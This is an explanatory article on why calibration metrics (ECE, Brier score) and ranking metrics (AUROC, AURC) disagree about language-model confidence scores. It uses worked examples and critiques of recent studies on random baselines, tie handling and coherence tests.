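# Why ranking metrics and calibration error disagree about language model confidence

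## What the metrics measure

A confidence score is a number that accompanies an answer and should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Language models make fluent mistakes, so people who deploy them want a score that lets the system show the answers that are probably right and hold back the rest or pass them to a person. To test a score, researchers mark a set of answers right or wrong and compare the marks with the scores. They have several standard metrics for this comparison, which often disagree about which score is better.

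### Where confidence scores come from

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a prompt that requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. The number the model writes is its stated (or "verbalized") confidence. Models can also state confidence in words, which someone then has to convert to numbers.

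Another method uses the model's token probabilities. A language model writes text in short units, called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Kim and Kang took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that an answer does not score lower merely for being long. A system can also ask the model the same question, say, ten times and use the share of samples that agree with the answer as the confidence score.

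Confidence scores do not all measure the same thing. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that token probabilities measure how likely the tokens are, not whether the answer is correct. A model that splits its probability between "New York" and "New York City" may give each a middling value even when both are right. The paper also distinguishes confidence before a model reasons about a question, which estimates the model's chance of solving it, from confidence afterwards, which concerns the answer it produced.

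*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) separates the task of ordering predictions by uncertainty from the task of turning that order into accurate probabilities. A score can be useful for ordering without being a probability, because any real number can be ranked. Calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, requires numbers between 0 and 1.

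Take a model that gives 100 answers, 70 of them right. Its base accuracy, the share of right answers when it withholds none, is 70%. Two methods attach confidence scores to these same answers:

| Score | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| A | 0.55 | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| B | 0.99 | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| B | 0.90 | 40 | 13 | 32.5% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated. Score B is far too high for its lower group, but its two groups differ much more in accuracy than Score A's.

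### Calibration error

A score is calibrated when, of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

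Here N is the number of answers, and n, acc and conf are the size, accuracy and mean confidence of bin m. Lower is better. With one bin for each confidence value, the example works out as follows:

- Score A: 0.60 × |0.80 − 0.80| + 0.40 × |0.55 − 0.55| = 0.
- Score B: 0.60 × |0.95 − 0.99| + 0.40 × |0.325 − 0.90| = 0.024 + 0.230 = 0.254.

On average, B's confidence differs from its accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Nearly all of this error comes from the 40 answers it gave with 0.90 confidence, of which only 13 are right.

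The ECE can depend on the choice of bins. Kim and Kang used ten bins of equal width, with the last running from 0.9 to 1, so both of B's values would fall in the same bin. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, used fifteen, which would put them in separate bins. B's ECE is 0.254 either way, because B is overconfident in both groups and the gaps add up. If B were overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, the gaps would partly cancel in a shared bin and the ECE would be too low.

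Scores can also be perfectly calibrated by this measure without being informative. Giving all 100 answers a score of 0.70 would result in zero ECE, since 70% of them are right. Finlay and colleagues warn that such a score looks well calibrated but doesn't show which answers are wrong.

### Ranking quality

AUROC measures whether right answers score above wrong ones. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

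$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{right}}>s_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{right}}=s_{\text{wrong}})$$

An uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. In the example there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the whole calculation is counting:

| Pairs | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer higher | 48 × 18 = 864 | 57 × 27 = 1,539 |
| Tied | 48 × 12 + 22 × 18 = 972 | 57 × 3 + 13 × 27 = 522 |
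| Wrong answer higher | 22 × 12 = 264 | 13 × 3 = 39 |
| AUROC | (864 + 486) / 2,100 = 0.643 | (1,539 + 261) / 2,100 = 0.857 |

B's AUROC of 0.857 is well above A's. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so replacing B's scores of 0.99 and 0.90 with 0.2 and 0.1, or with 7 and 3, would not change it. Nearly half of A's pairs are ties because A uses only two scores, and many right and wrong answers receive each one.

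### Risk and coverage

AUROC summarises an ordering without reference to any decision. The next metrics assume a system that gives the answers whose confidence is at least a chosen threshold τ and withholds the rest. The withheld answers can be kept for review. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) studies software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, where an expert can still look at the low-confidence candidates.

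If n(τ) answers pass the threshold and e(τ) of them are wrong, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{n(\tau)}{N},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{e(\tau)}{n(\tau)}$$

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With score A and a threshold of 0.80, the system answers 60% of the questions with a selective risk of 12/60, or 20%. With score B, a threshold of 0.99 gives the same coverage and a selective risk of 3/60, or 5%. At full coverage, the selective risk is 30% with either score because the system answers every question, including the 30 it gets wrong.

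Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. For one image classifier, Geifman and colleagues found a risk of about 29% at full coverage and about 6% when the system kept only the more confident half of its predictions. They then proposed the area under this curve, AURC, as a single number for comparing scores. With the answers in order from most to least confident, and e_k the number of wrong ones among the first k,

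$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{e_k}{k}$$

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the error rate to expect when somebody picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Some researchers plot accuracy instead of risk. The area under that accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) is 1 minus AURC, apart from differences in how ties and the ends of the curve are handled.

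Ties need more care here than in AUROC, because the formula assumes a strict order and the example has none within each group. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the expected risk when the order within a tied group is random. If t answers come before the group, a of them wrong, and the group has g answers, b of them wrong, then after the first j members of the group the expected risk is

$$\frac{a+jb/g}{t+j}$$

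For score A, the risk is therefore 20% at every step up to the 60th answer, and (12 + 0.45j)/(60 + j) after j of the 40 doubtful answers have been added. Averaging over all 100 steps gives 0.224 for A and 0.110 for B. In a very large population with the same proportions, the average becomes an integral over coverage, and the values are 0.223 and 0.108. On average, B's users would see about half as many errors among the answers they receive.

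Other conventions for handling ties give different values. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample formula in which all answers with the same confidence enter together, so A gets 0.24 and B gets 0.15. Code that sorts tied answers by their position in the file causes a more serious problem. If the right answers came first in each of A's groups, its AURC would be 0.093, better than B's under random ordering; if the wrong ones came first, it would be 0.438.

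Tied scores are a practical problem when models state their confidence. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), the model's single-query confidence score took only four distinct values, and over 91% of the scores were tied. The study broke ties at random and averaged over 200 draws. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) adds a tiny amount of random noise to each score, which also orders tied scores randomly.

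An AURC is hard to interpret without knowing the range achievable at the model's base accuracy. At 70% base accuracy, a random ordering has an expected AURC of 0.30, and even a perfect ranking cannot reach zero, because at high coverage the system must give some wrong answers. Geifman and colleagues' approximation gives a minimum of 0.30 + 0.70 × ln 0.70, or about 0.05. Both values change with base accuracy, which is why corrected forms of AURC exist.

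### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence s and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. A wrong answer at 0.99 adds 0.98 before averaging, and a right answer at 0.55 adds 0.20. Over the 100 answers, the average is 0.195 for score A and 0.249 for score B. B's 27 wrong answers at 0.90 account for 0.219 of its average.

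So the Brier score sides with ECE in this example, although B is much better at separating right from wrong. A decomposition shows why. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, first published it, in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, adapted to confidence, with n answers in group k, mean confidence conf and accuracy acc, and with base accuracy ā, it runs

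$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_k-\mathrm{conf}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

Forecasters call the calibration term "reliability", which is confusing because a larger value is worse. The term resembles ECE with squared gaps. Resolution is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy, and it has a minus sign because separation is good. Outcome variance depends only on how many answers are right, so the choice of confidence score does not affect it.

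| | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.195 |
| Score B | 0.133 | 0.094 | 0.21 | 0.249 |

A has no calibration error but very little resolution, because its groups are right 80% and 55% of the time, both fairly close to 70%. B has more than six times A's resolution, but its inflated confidence produces a calibration error larger than its resolution.

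In Siegert's derivation, the calibration error is the amount by which the Brier score improves when every confidence is replaced by the accuracy of its group. The resolution is the difference between this improved score and the Brier score obtained by setting every confidence to the base accuracy. The calibration error is therefore the part of the Brier score that better confidence values can remove without changing the groups.

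The identity is exact only when all answers in a group have the same confidence. With the ten bins above, B's 0.99s and 0.90s fall into the same bin. The resolution term is then zero, the calibration term is 0.065, and the parts add up to 0.275 instead of 0.249. Siegert attributes such mismatches to the variation of confidence within bins. The same merger leaves ECE unchanged, so an unchanged ECE does not guarantee that the decomposition still adds up.

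Resolution also differs from AUROC in that it ignores the order in which confidence ranks the groups. If B's two numbers were swapped, so that the good group got 0.90 and the bad group 0.99, resolution would stay at 0.094 because the groups would be as far apart in accuracy as before. AUROC would drop from 0.857 to 0.143 because the bad group would now rank above the good one.

### How the metrics come apart

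The four metrics split evenly on the example:

| Metric | Score A | Score B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.254 | A |
| AUROC | 0.643 | 0.857 | B |
| AURC | 0.223 | 0.108 | B |
| Brier score | 0.195 | 0.249 | A |

The metrics disagree partly because they depend on different properties of the scores. ECE depends on their numerical values, AUROC and AURC only on their order, and the Brier score on both. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue from this that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding which answers to withhold. They grant that calibration is useful, since with perfectly calibrated confidence, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate among accepted answers to at most 20%. Score A meets this limit, but no threshold on A brings the error rate below 20%. A threshold on B can reduce it to 5%, even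 though B's value of 0.90 is almost meaningless as a probability.

Base accuracy is another source of disagreement. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict stock movements. The first is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.95 confidence to every prediction. The second is right 40% of the time and assigns 0.6 to its right predictions and 0.4 to its wrong ones, so an investor who acts only on the 0.6 predictions is never wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for the first model and a perfect 1 for the second. AURC, where lower is better, is 0.05 for the first and roughly 0.23 for the second, because the first makes so few errors. The Brier score also varies with base accuracy, through the outcome variance.

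Galil and colleagues describe expected calibration error (ECE) as unaffected by overall accuracy, whereas Kim and Kang write that its value depends on accuracy. Both have a point. ECE can be zero at any level of accuracy if the confidence scores rise and fall with accuracy. But if the scores stay the same and a stricter grader marks more answers wrong, the gaps between confidence and accuracy change, and so does ECE.

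The metrics also penalize the same mistake differently. Among 100 answers, a wrong one in the most confident position counts in all 100 of the error rates that AURC averages and adds 0.052 to it. In the least confident position, it counts only in the last and adds 0.0001. AUROC penalizes a wrong answer in proportion to the number of right answers ranked below it. Two confidence scores with the same AUROC can therefore have different AURCs if one ranks a few of its mistakes at the very top. The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer by the square of its stated confidence, regardless of rank, so wrong answers at 0.99 and 0.90 receive similar penalties. In ECE, changing one right answer to a wrong one adds 0.01 if its bin is already overconfident, whether the stated confidence was 60% or 99%.

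## Random scores that beat real methods on calibration error

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared six confidence scores for the language model Qwen3-32B. As a control, they gave every answer a random score. The random scores had the second-lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the seven, but the worst AUROC and AUARC (area under the accuracy-rejection curve). The model's token probabilities scored higher than its stated confidence on AUARC but lower on AUROC, although both metrics reward a good ranking.

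### Methods and results

The model had to classify short texts from four datasets. SST-2 has 872 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, and SST-5 has 2,210, rated on a five-point scale. The Yahoo dataset has 6,000 question titles in ten topics, and ESCI has 8,604 pairs of an Amazon search query and a product, in four classes of relevance.

For plain stated confidence, the researchers asked the model for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100. They also ran this prompt four times, with random variation in the model's output, and averaged the stated numbers. With a "top-2" prompt, they asked for the two best guesses with a probability for each, and used the probability of the first. For consistency sampling, they asked four times for a label alone and used the share of replies that gave the most common label. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the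 label it wrote, so it needed only one reply.

The sixth method is their own. When a model writes "95", it has also computed probabilities for the digits it did not write, and the method averages over them:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

If the model gave the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.8, the tens digit 8 a probability of 0.2, and the units digit 5 a probability of 1, the score would be 93 instead of 95. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which Merdjanovska and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation.

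The results are averages over the four datasets. The last column is the share of answers whose score is one of the method's five most common values, so a high figure means many ties.

| Method | AUROC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | AUARC (higher is better) | In five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated, top-2 prompt | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 93% |
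| Stated, mean of four | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Stated, digit-weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1% |
| Consistency sampling | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 0% |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 0.652 | 0% |

The random scores' AUROC of 0.482 is close enough to the expected 0.5 that chance could explain the difference. If the model got 5% of the SST-2 sentences wrong, that dataset had only about 44 errors, and the AUROC on that dataset alone would have a standard error of about 0.045.

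### How a random score gets a low calibration error

Merdjanovska and colleagues drew the random scores uniformly between 0 and 1. Such scores have no connection with correctness, so the answers in every bin have roughly the same accuracy, namely the base accuracy a. A bin at confidence s has a gap of |a − s|, and with narrow bins the expected ECE is the average gap:

$$\int_0^1|a-s|\,ds=\frac{a^2+(1-a)^2}{2}=a^2-a+\tfrac12$$

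At a base accuracy of 65%, random scores have an ECE of 0.27. That is a large error, but an informative score can easily have a larger one. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE is mean confidence minus base accuracy. At 65% accuracy, such an overconfident score therefore does worse than random numbers once its mean confidence passes 0.92, however well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Random numbers are too high for some answers and too low for others, and many land fairly near 65% by luck.

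The reported value of 0.223 is nevertheless hard to reconcile with uniform draws. The formula's minimum is 0.25, at 50% accuracy. A random order has an expected AUARC equal to base accuracy, so the table's AUARC of 0.652 implies an average accuracy of about 65%. The formula gives 0.27 at that accuracy, and because it is convex, differences in accuracy between the datasets can only raise the average ECE. The random baseline should therefore have scored at least 0.27. The paper does not give its number of bins, but ten equal bins would also give 0.27, and chance fluctuations within bins tend to raise ECE.

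The results for a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, contain a similar puzzle. The random scores have an ECE of 0.225 both with and without reasoning (text in which the model works through the problem before answering), although their AUARC, and so presumably the accuracy, rises from 0.665 to 0.716. The formula predicts that ECE would rise from 0.28 to 0.30.

With an ECE of 0.27, the random numbers would rank fifth of seven at best. They might still beat token probability and consistency sampling, but not stated confidence. They also came second in only one setting. In the printed figures for Claude, they did worse than all three kinds of stated confidence and better only than consistency sampling. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, plain stated confidence had an ECE of 0.217, slightly better than random. The published ranking is therefore weak evidence that random scores generally do well on ECE.

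A simpler example doesn't depend on any doubtful numbers. If the random scores came from a narrow band around the base accuracy, a, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be small in every bin. If the band shrank to the single value a, every answer would get the same score, as in the 100-answer example. The ECE of this constant score is zero because confidence and accuracy both equal a in its only bin.

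Its AUROC is always 0.5. Take any right answer and any wrong one. Their scores are equal, so the probability that the right one scores higher is 0 and the probability of a tie is 1:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=0+\tfrac12\times1=0.5$$

The proof requires only that the model got at least one answer right and at least one wrong. A constant score has zero resolution in the Brier decomposition.

The constant is easy to obtain by measuring the model's base accuracy on a labelled sample, and it can then be attached to every future answer. This is a form of recalibration, and it would have beaten all six methods in the table on ECE if done separately for each dataset. A low ECE after recalibration may therefore mean only that the recalibration moved all the scores towards the average.

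### Token probability against stated confidence

In the second reversal, token probability has the lower AUROC (0.623 against 0.661) but the higher AUARC (0.723 against 0.713). Calibration cannot cause this, because neither metric depends on the numerical values of the scores.

One possible cause is that the two methods scored different answers. The prompt for token probability asked only for a label, while the prompt for stated confidence also asked for a number, which can change the label the model gives. AUARC depends on how many answers are right as well as on their order. Raising base accuracy by one percentage point raises AUARC by a full point if the ranking is useless, and by about 0.4 points if the ranking is perfect and accuracy is 65%. If asking for a confidence lowered accuracy by one or two points, that could therefore explain the 0.010 difference. The published tables do not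 give each method's accuracy, so this explanation is unconfirmed, and a fair comparison would need both scores on the same answers.

Averaging over datasets can also make AUROC and AUARC favour different methods, even if they agree on every individual dataset. As an invented example, suppose that token probability had an AUROC 0.25 lower than stated confidence on SST-2 and 0.033 higher on each of the other three datasets. The mean difference would be −0.038, as in the table, even though token probability ranked better on three datasets out of four. AUARC would give SST-2 much less influence, because at 95% accuracy a perfect ranking has an AUARC only 0.05 above a random one, compared with 0.33 at 55% accuracy. The small gains on the other datasets could then outweigh the loss on SST-2.

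The reversal also disappears when Qwen3-32B reasons before it answers. Stated confidence then scores higher on both metrics, with an AUROC of 0.659 against 0.529 and an AUARC of 0.739 against 0.711. This is probably because the reasoning usually determines the label before the model writes it, so the label's token probability is close to 1 whether or not the label is right.

Ties are a third possible cause, and here there is direct evidence, because Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated AUARC in two ways.

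### Lines, steps and ties

On SST-2, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. The accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy among the remaining answers against the share withheld, therefore has very few points that correspond to a real threshold. Calculating the area under the curve requires connecting these points, either with straight lines or with steps that keep accuracy at its previous value until the next threshold.

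The choice changed the order of the methods almost completely:

| Method | AUARC with lines | Rank | AUARC with steps | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated, top-2 prompt | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Stated, mean of four | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Token probability has almost no ties, so its AUARC stays the same when lines replace steps. Consistency sampling counts only four replies, so it can take at most four values, and it falls from first to last. It also falls from first to last among the four methods for Claude. With lines, stated confidence beats token probability on both AUARC and AUROC, so the second reversal occurs only with steps.

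Merdjanovska and colleagues call steps the correct choice and recommend them as a standard. One test is to compare steps with the expected accuracy of a system that breaks ties at random, as in the earlier calculation of AURC. Such a system can withhold any share of the answers, including half of those at 95%. As it adds answers from a less accurate group, its expected accuracy falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so its curve lies below the straight line between the two thresholds and above the step. The most confident group has no group above it, so expected accuracy within it is the same at every coverage, and the step is exactly right. The straight line is badly wrong there because the accuracy-rejection curve by convention ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system withholds everything. A line from the last real threshold to that end point credits the score with accuracy that no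 threshold achieves.

The scores A and B from the 100-answer example show how much this matters. A's groups are 60 answers at 80% accuracy and 40 at 55%; B's are 60 at 95% and 40 at 32.5%. With a constant score added, and in a large population with these proportions, the areas are:

| Score | Steps | Random ties | Lines ending at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| Score A | 0.760 | 0.777 | 0.840 |
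| Score B | 0.850 | 0.892 | 0.915 |

With straight lines, the constant beats score A. At 65% accuracy the constant would get 0.825, more than any method in the Qwen3-32B comparison. This explains how consistency sampling could come first. A model usually repeats its answer, so the score is nearly constant. Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to reject this calculation.

Their case for steps is weaker. Steps understate the random-tie value by 0.017 for A and 0.042 for B. Straight lines between the real thresholds, followed by a flat stretch for the most confident group, would give 0.780 for A and 0.900 for B, both closer to that value. So most of the error comes from the last line, which runs to the artificial end point.

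They also argue that breaking ties at random approximates linear interpolation and so gives overly optimistic scores. The approximation roughly holds between two real thresholds, but not within the most confident group, where random tie-breaking gives a flat curve on average. It is also unclear why the scores should count as optimistic, since a system can actually withhold tied answers at random.

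Their SST-2 example illustrates this. With stated confidence, withholding 23.6% of the answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next threshold gave 98.7% but withheld 39.7%. Reaching at least 98% therefore meant withholding 39.7%, whereas the digit-weighted score reached 98% by withholding 28.1%. The percentages imply 14 errors among the answers kept at the first threshold and 7 at the second, so the 140 answers between them contained 7 errors. Stated confidence could not separate those 140 because they were tied. Withholding about two dozen of them at random would bring expected accuracy to 98% with about 26% withheld in total, slightly less than the digit-weighted score withheld to reach the same target.

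Steps describe a system that must treat equal scores equally, for example because its operators can set only a threshold and do not want identical cases handled differently. A finer score is useful in such a system, but a comparison based on steps measures the ranking and the number of available thresholds together. With steps, the digit-weighted score gains 2.3 points of AUARC over plain stated confidence, but it gains only 0.9 points of AUROC, where ties count as half. Both scores come from the same prompt and the same answers, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the difference. Some of the AUARC gain probably comes from removing the penalty for ties.

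The treatment of AUROC shows the same inconsistency. Merdjanovska and colleagues write that steps are its default and cite the biostatistician John Muschelli, but he found the opposite in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019). He computed the AUROC of a yes-or-no predictor on 169 cases with standard software in R, Python, SAS and Stata. Nearly all of it returned 0.604, the value with straight lines and half credit for ties. Only one Stata command returned 0.364, the value with steps. The Python library scikit-learn also uses straight lines for AUROC, because its dedicated AUROC function calls the same auc function that Merdjanovska and colleagues found in the code of earlier AUARC studies (*Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*). It uses steps by default only for average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve.

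Muschelli does prefer steps, so the citation has some basis. He argues that a yes-or-no test reaches only one point on the curve besides the two trivial ends, so a sloping line gives a false impression of intermediate settings. He also quotes the machine-learning researcher Tom Fawcett, who counters that the curve should show expected performance, which is the average over the orders in which tied cases might fall. For AUROC, this average is exactly the straight line, because each axis is a simple count of right or wrong answers. Steps would give score A an AUROC of 864/2,100, or 0.41, which is below the 0.5 of random numbers even though A is informative.

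Accuracy among the accepted answers is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both change, so a straight line is not exact. *Area under Precision-Recall Curves for Weighted and Unweighted Data* describes the same problem for precision, the share of accepted cases that are correct. It discusses fixing this by interpolating the underlying counts and then computing the ratio. For accuracy against coverage, this gives the random-tie curve above.

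Merdjanovska and colleagues say that scikit-learn's AUROC function interpolates correctly, so their AUROC column presumably gives half credit for ties, while their AUARC column uses steps. That mismatch alone could produce the second reversal. Breaking ties at random would put the AUARC of stated confidence somewhere between 0.713 and 0.758, and a gain of only 0.010 would bring it level with token probability. The average results are not detailed enough to calculate the exact value. Consistency sampling would stay last in any case. If at least half its answers were unanimous and the rest are treated as a single group, breaking ties at random would raise its AUARC from 0.683 to about 0.70 at most.

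### Testing whether confidence is coherent

Giving every answer the same confidence score can produce a low ECE, but AUROC shows that the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that adding a ranking metric is still not enough. People who read confidence as a probability also expect it to obey the rules of probability, and neither metric checks this. For example, a model could be 90% confident in each of two answers that cannot both be right.

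They start with the constant score and point out that calibration depends on both the score and the set of questions. A constant of 0.65 is perfectly calibrated on a mixture of questions where the model is 65% accurate, but off by 0.30 on a subset where it is 95% accurate. Their formal example is less persuasive because it selects exactly the questions the model got wrong. Any confidence above zero is too high on those questions, so even an ideal forecaster who was properly uncertain would fail. Splits by topic or difficulty, which they also mention, do not have this problem.

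Their proposed set of metrics, C1, keeps calibration and AUROC and adds five tests:

- The confidences in all the different answers to a question should sum to 1.
- Confidence in a two-step question should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second, given the first.
- Confidence in the whole two-step question should not exceed confidence in its second step once the model has the answer to the first.
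- Confidence should stay the same when someone rewords the question.
- Confidence should stay the same when someone rewords the answer.

Matta and colleagues applied the tests to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. They compared three measures of confidence: the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the share of 16 sampled answers with the same meaning. For calibration they used the root mean square of the bin gaps, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. Agreement among samples did far better than the other two on both usual criteria. Its calibration error was 0.251, against 0.778 for stated confidence and 0.700 for the True-or-False probability. Its AUROC was 0.825, against 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for the True-or-False probability.

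It nevertheless broke the third rule on 31% of the two-step questions, where the model's answers agreed less after it had received the first half of the solution. Stated confidence seemed more coherent, but only because it was nearly always close to 1, and the product of two such values is also close to 1. It broke the first rule badly, since its confidences in the different answers to one question should sum to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average.

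These results support using several metrics more strongly than they support the abstract's claim that widely used scores break the rules "despite appearing well-calibrated", because stated confidence was very badly calibrated here. Some of the 31% may also be due to chance, since with 16 samples two nearly equal confidences can fall in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues reply that more samples made the inconsistencies clearer, but the evidence they report is the change in confidence under rewording, not how often the third rule was broken. They also note that sampling may not reflect what the model believes, in which case the fault lies with the score rather than the model's beliefs.

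When Matta and colleagues told the smaller LLaMA-3-8B model to think step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212 and its deviation from the product rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144. But rewording a question still changed the model's confidence by nearly as much as before (0.488, down from 0.498). This comparison used 200 questions for each task.

The constant score is also a useful check on the new tests. It never changes with wording, so it passes both rewording tests, and it passes the third rule because equal confidences are allowed. It fails the product rule, since 0.7 is not 0.7 × 0.7, and its confidences in several answers generally do not sum to 1. Random scores pass far fewer tests because two independent draws for the same question differ by a third on average. *Calibration Is Not Enough (2026)* proposes a test that requires confidence to stay stable under rewording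 and to change when the meaning of the answer changes, and the constant score fails the second requirement. The paper reports that common methods with good calibration or ranking often fail one requirement or the other.

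## A model with worse calibration and better ranking

A confidence score can be far too high and still rank answers well. Li, Liu and Zhang (2026) found such a score in *The Confidence Paradox*, which compared two small open language models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. LLaDA-8B had a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than Qwen2.5-7B, 31.2% against 11.7%, but a better AUROC, 0.826 against 0.611. They then removed more than half of LLaDA's calibration error with a single fitted number, and its AUROC stayed the same.

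### The two models and their confidence scores

Qwen2.5-7B is autoregressive, like most language models. It generates text from left to right, and the probability of each token depends only on the text before it. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model. It starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps, 128 in this experiment, so its prediction for one position can also use later text.

Each model's confidence score was the mean probability of the tokens in its response. Qwen's probabilities came from generation. For LLaDA, Li and colleagues ran the model once more over its finished response and took each token's probability from that pass. The extra pass made a large difference. Without it, the probabilities from the last generation step gave an AUROC of only 0.547, and the average over all steps gave 0.724.

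| GSM8K | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| ECE | 31.2% | 11.7% |
| AUROC | 0.826 | 0.611 |
| Mean confidence, right minus wrong answers | 9.7 points | 1.3 points |
| AURC | 0.176 | 0.144 |
| Brier score | 0.299 | 0.172 |

Li and colleagues used a bootstrap to test whether the choice of problems could explain the differences. They drew 2,000 random samples from the test set, with replacement, and recalculated both differences on each. The AUROC difference of 0.215 has a 95% interval of 0.170 to 0.259, and the ECE difference of 19.5 percentage points has a 95% interval of 16.2 to 22.7. Both intervals are far from zero, but they only account for variation in which problems were chosen, so a different prompt could still give a different result.

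Both models' ECE values stayed the same with 10, 15 or 30 bins, which suggests that confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin. In that case ECE equals mean confidence minus base accuracy, so mean confidence was about 94.1% for LLaDA and 91.5% for Qwen. Of the 19.5-point difference in ECE, 16.9 points come from LLaDA's lower accuracy and 2.6 from its higher confidence. AURC also favours Qwen, because Qwen makes fewer errors.

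### What an increasing map leaves unchanged

Suppose that a function g is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always gets a higher new value. Then for any two answers i and j,

$$s_i>s_j\iff g(s_i)>g(s_j),\qquad s_i=s_j\iff g(s_i)=g(s_j)$$

AUROC depends only on which answer scores higher in each pair of one right and one wrong answer, and on which pairs tie. The map preserves both, so AUROC cannot change.

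For AURC, take any threshold τ. The answers that pass τ on the old scores are exactly those that pass g(τ) on the new ones:

$$\{i:s_i\ge\tau\}=\{i:g(s_i)\ge g(\tau)\}$$

Each threshold therefore has a counterpart with the same coverage and selective risk. Tied groups also stay the same, so the area is unchanged under any convention for ties that ignores the scores' values.

ECE has no such protection. In score B from the 100-answer example, the two groups are 95% and 32.5% right, and any two confidences in the same order rank the answers equally well (the original ones are in the second row):

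| Confidence, better group | Confidence, worse group | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.108 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.254 | 0.857 | 0.108 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.684 | 0.857 | 0.108 |

The map has to be strictly increasing, because a map with flat stretches gives the same score to answers that had different scores. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, fits a step function, so it may change AUROC slightly.

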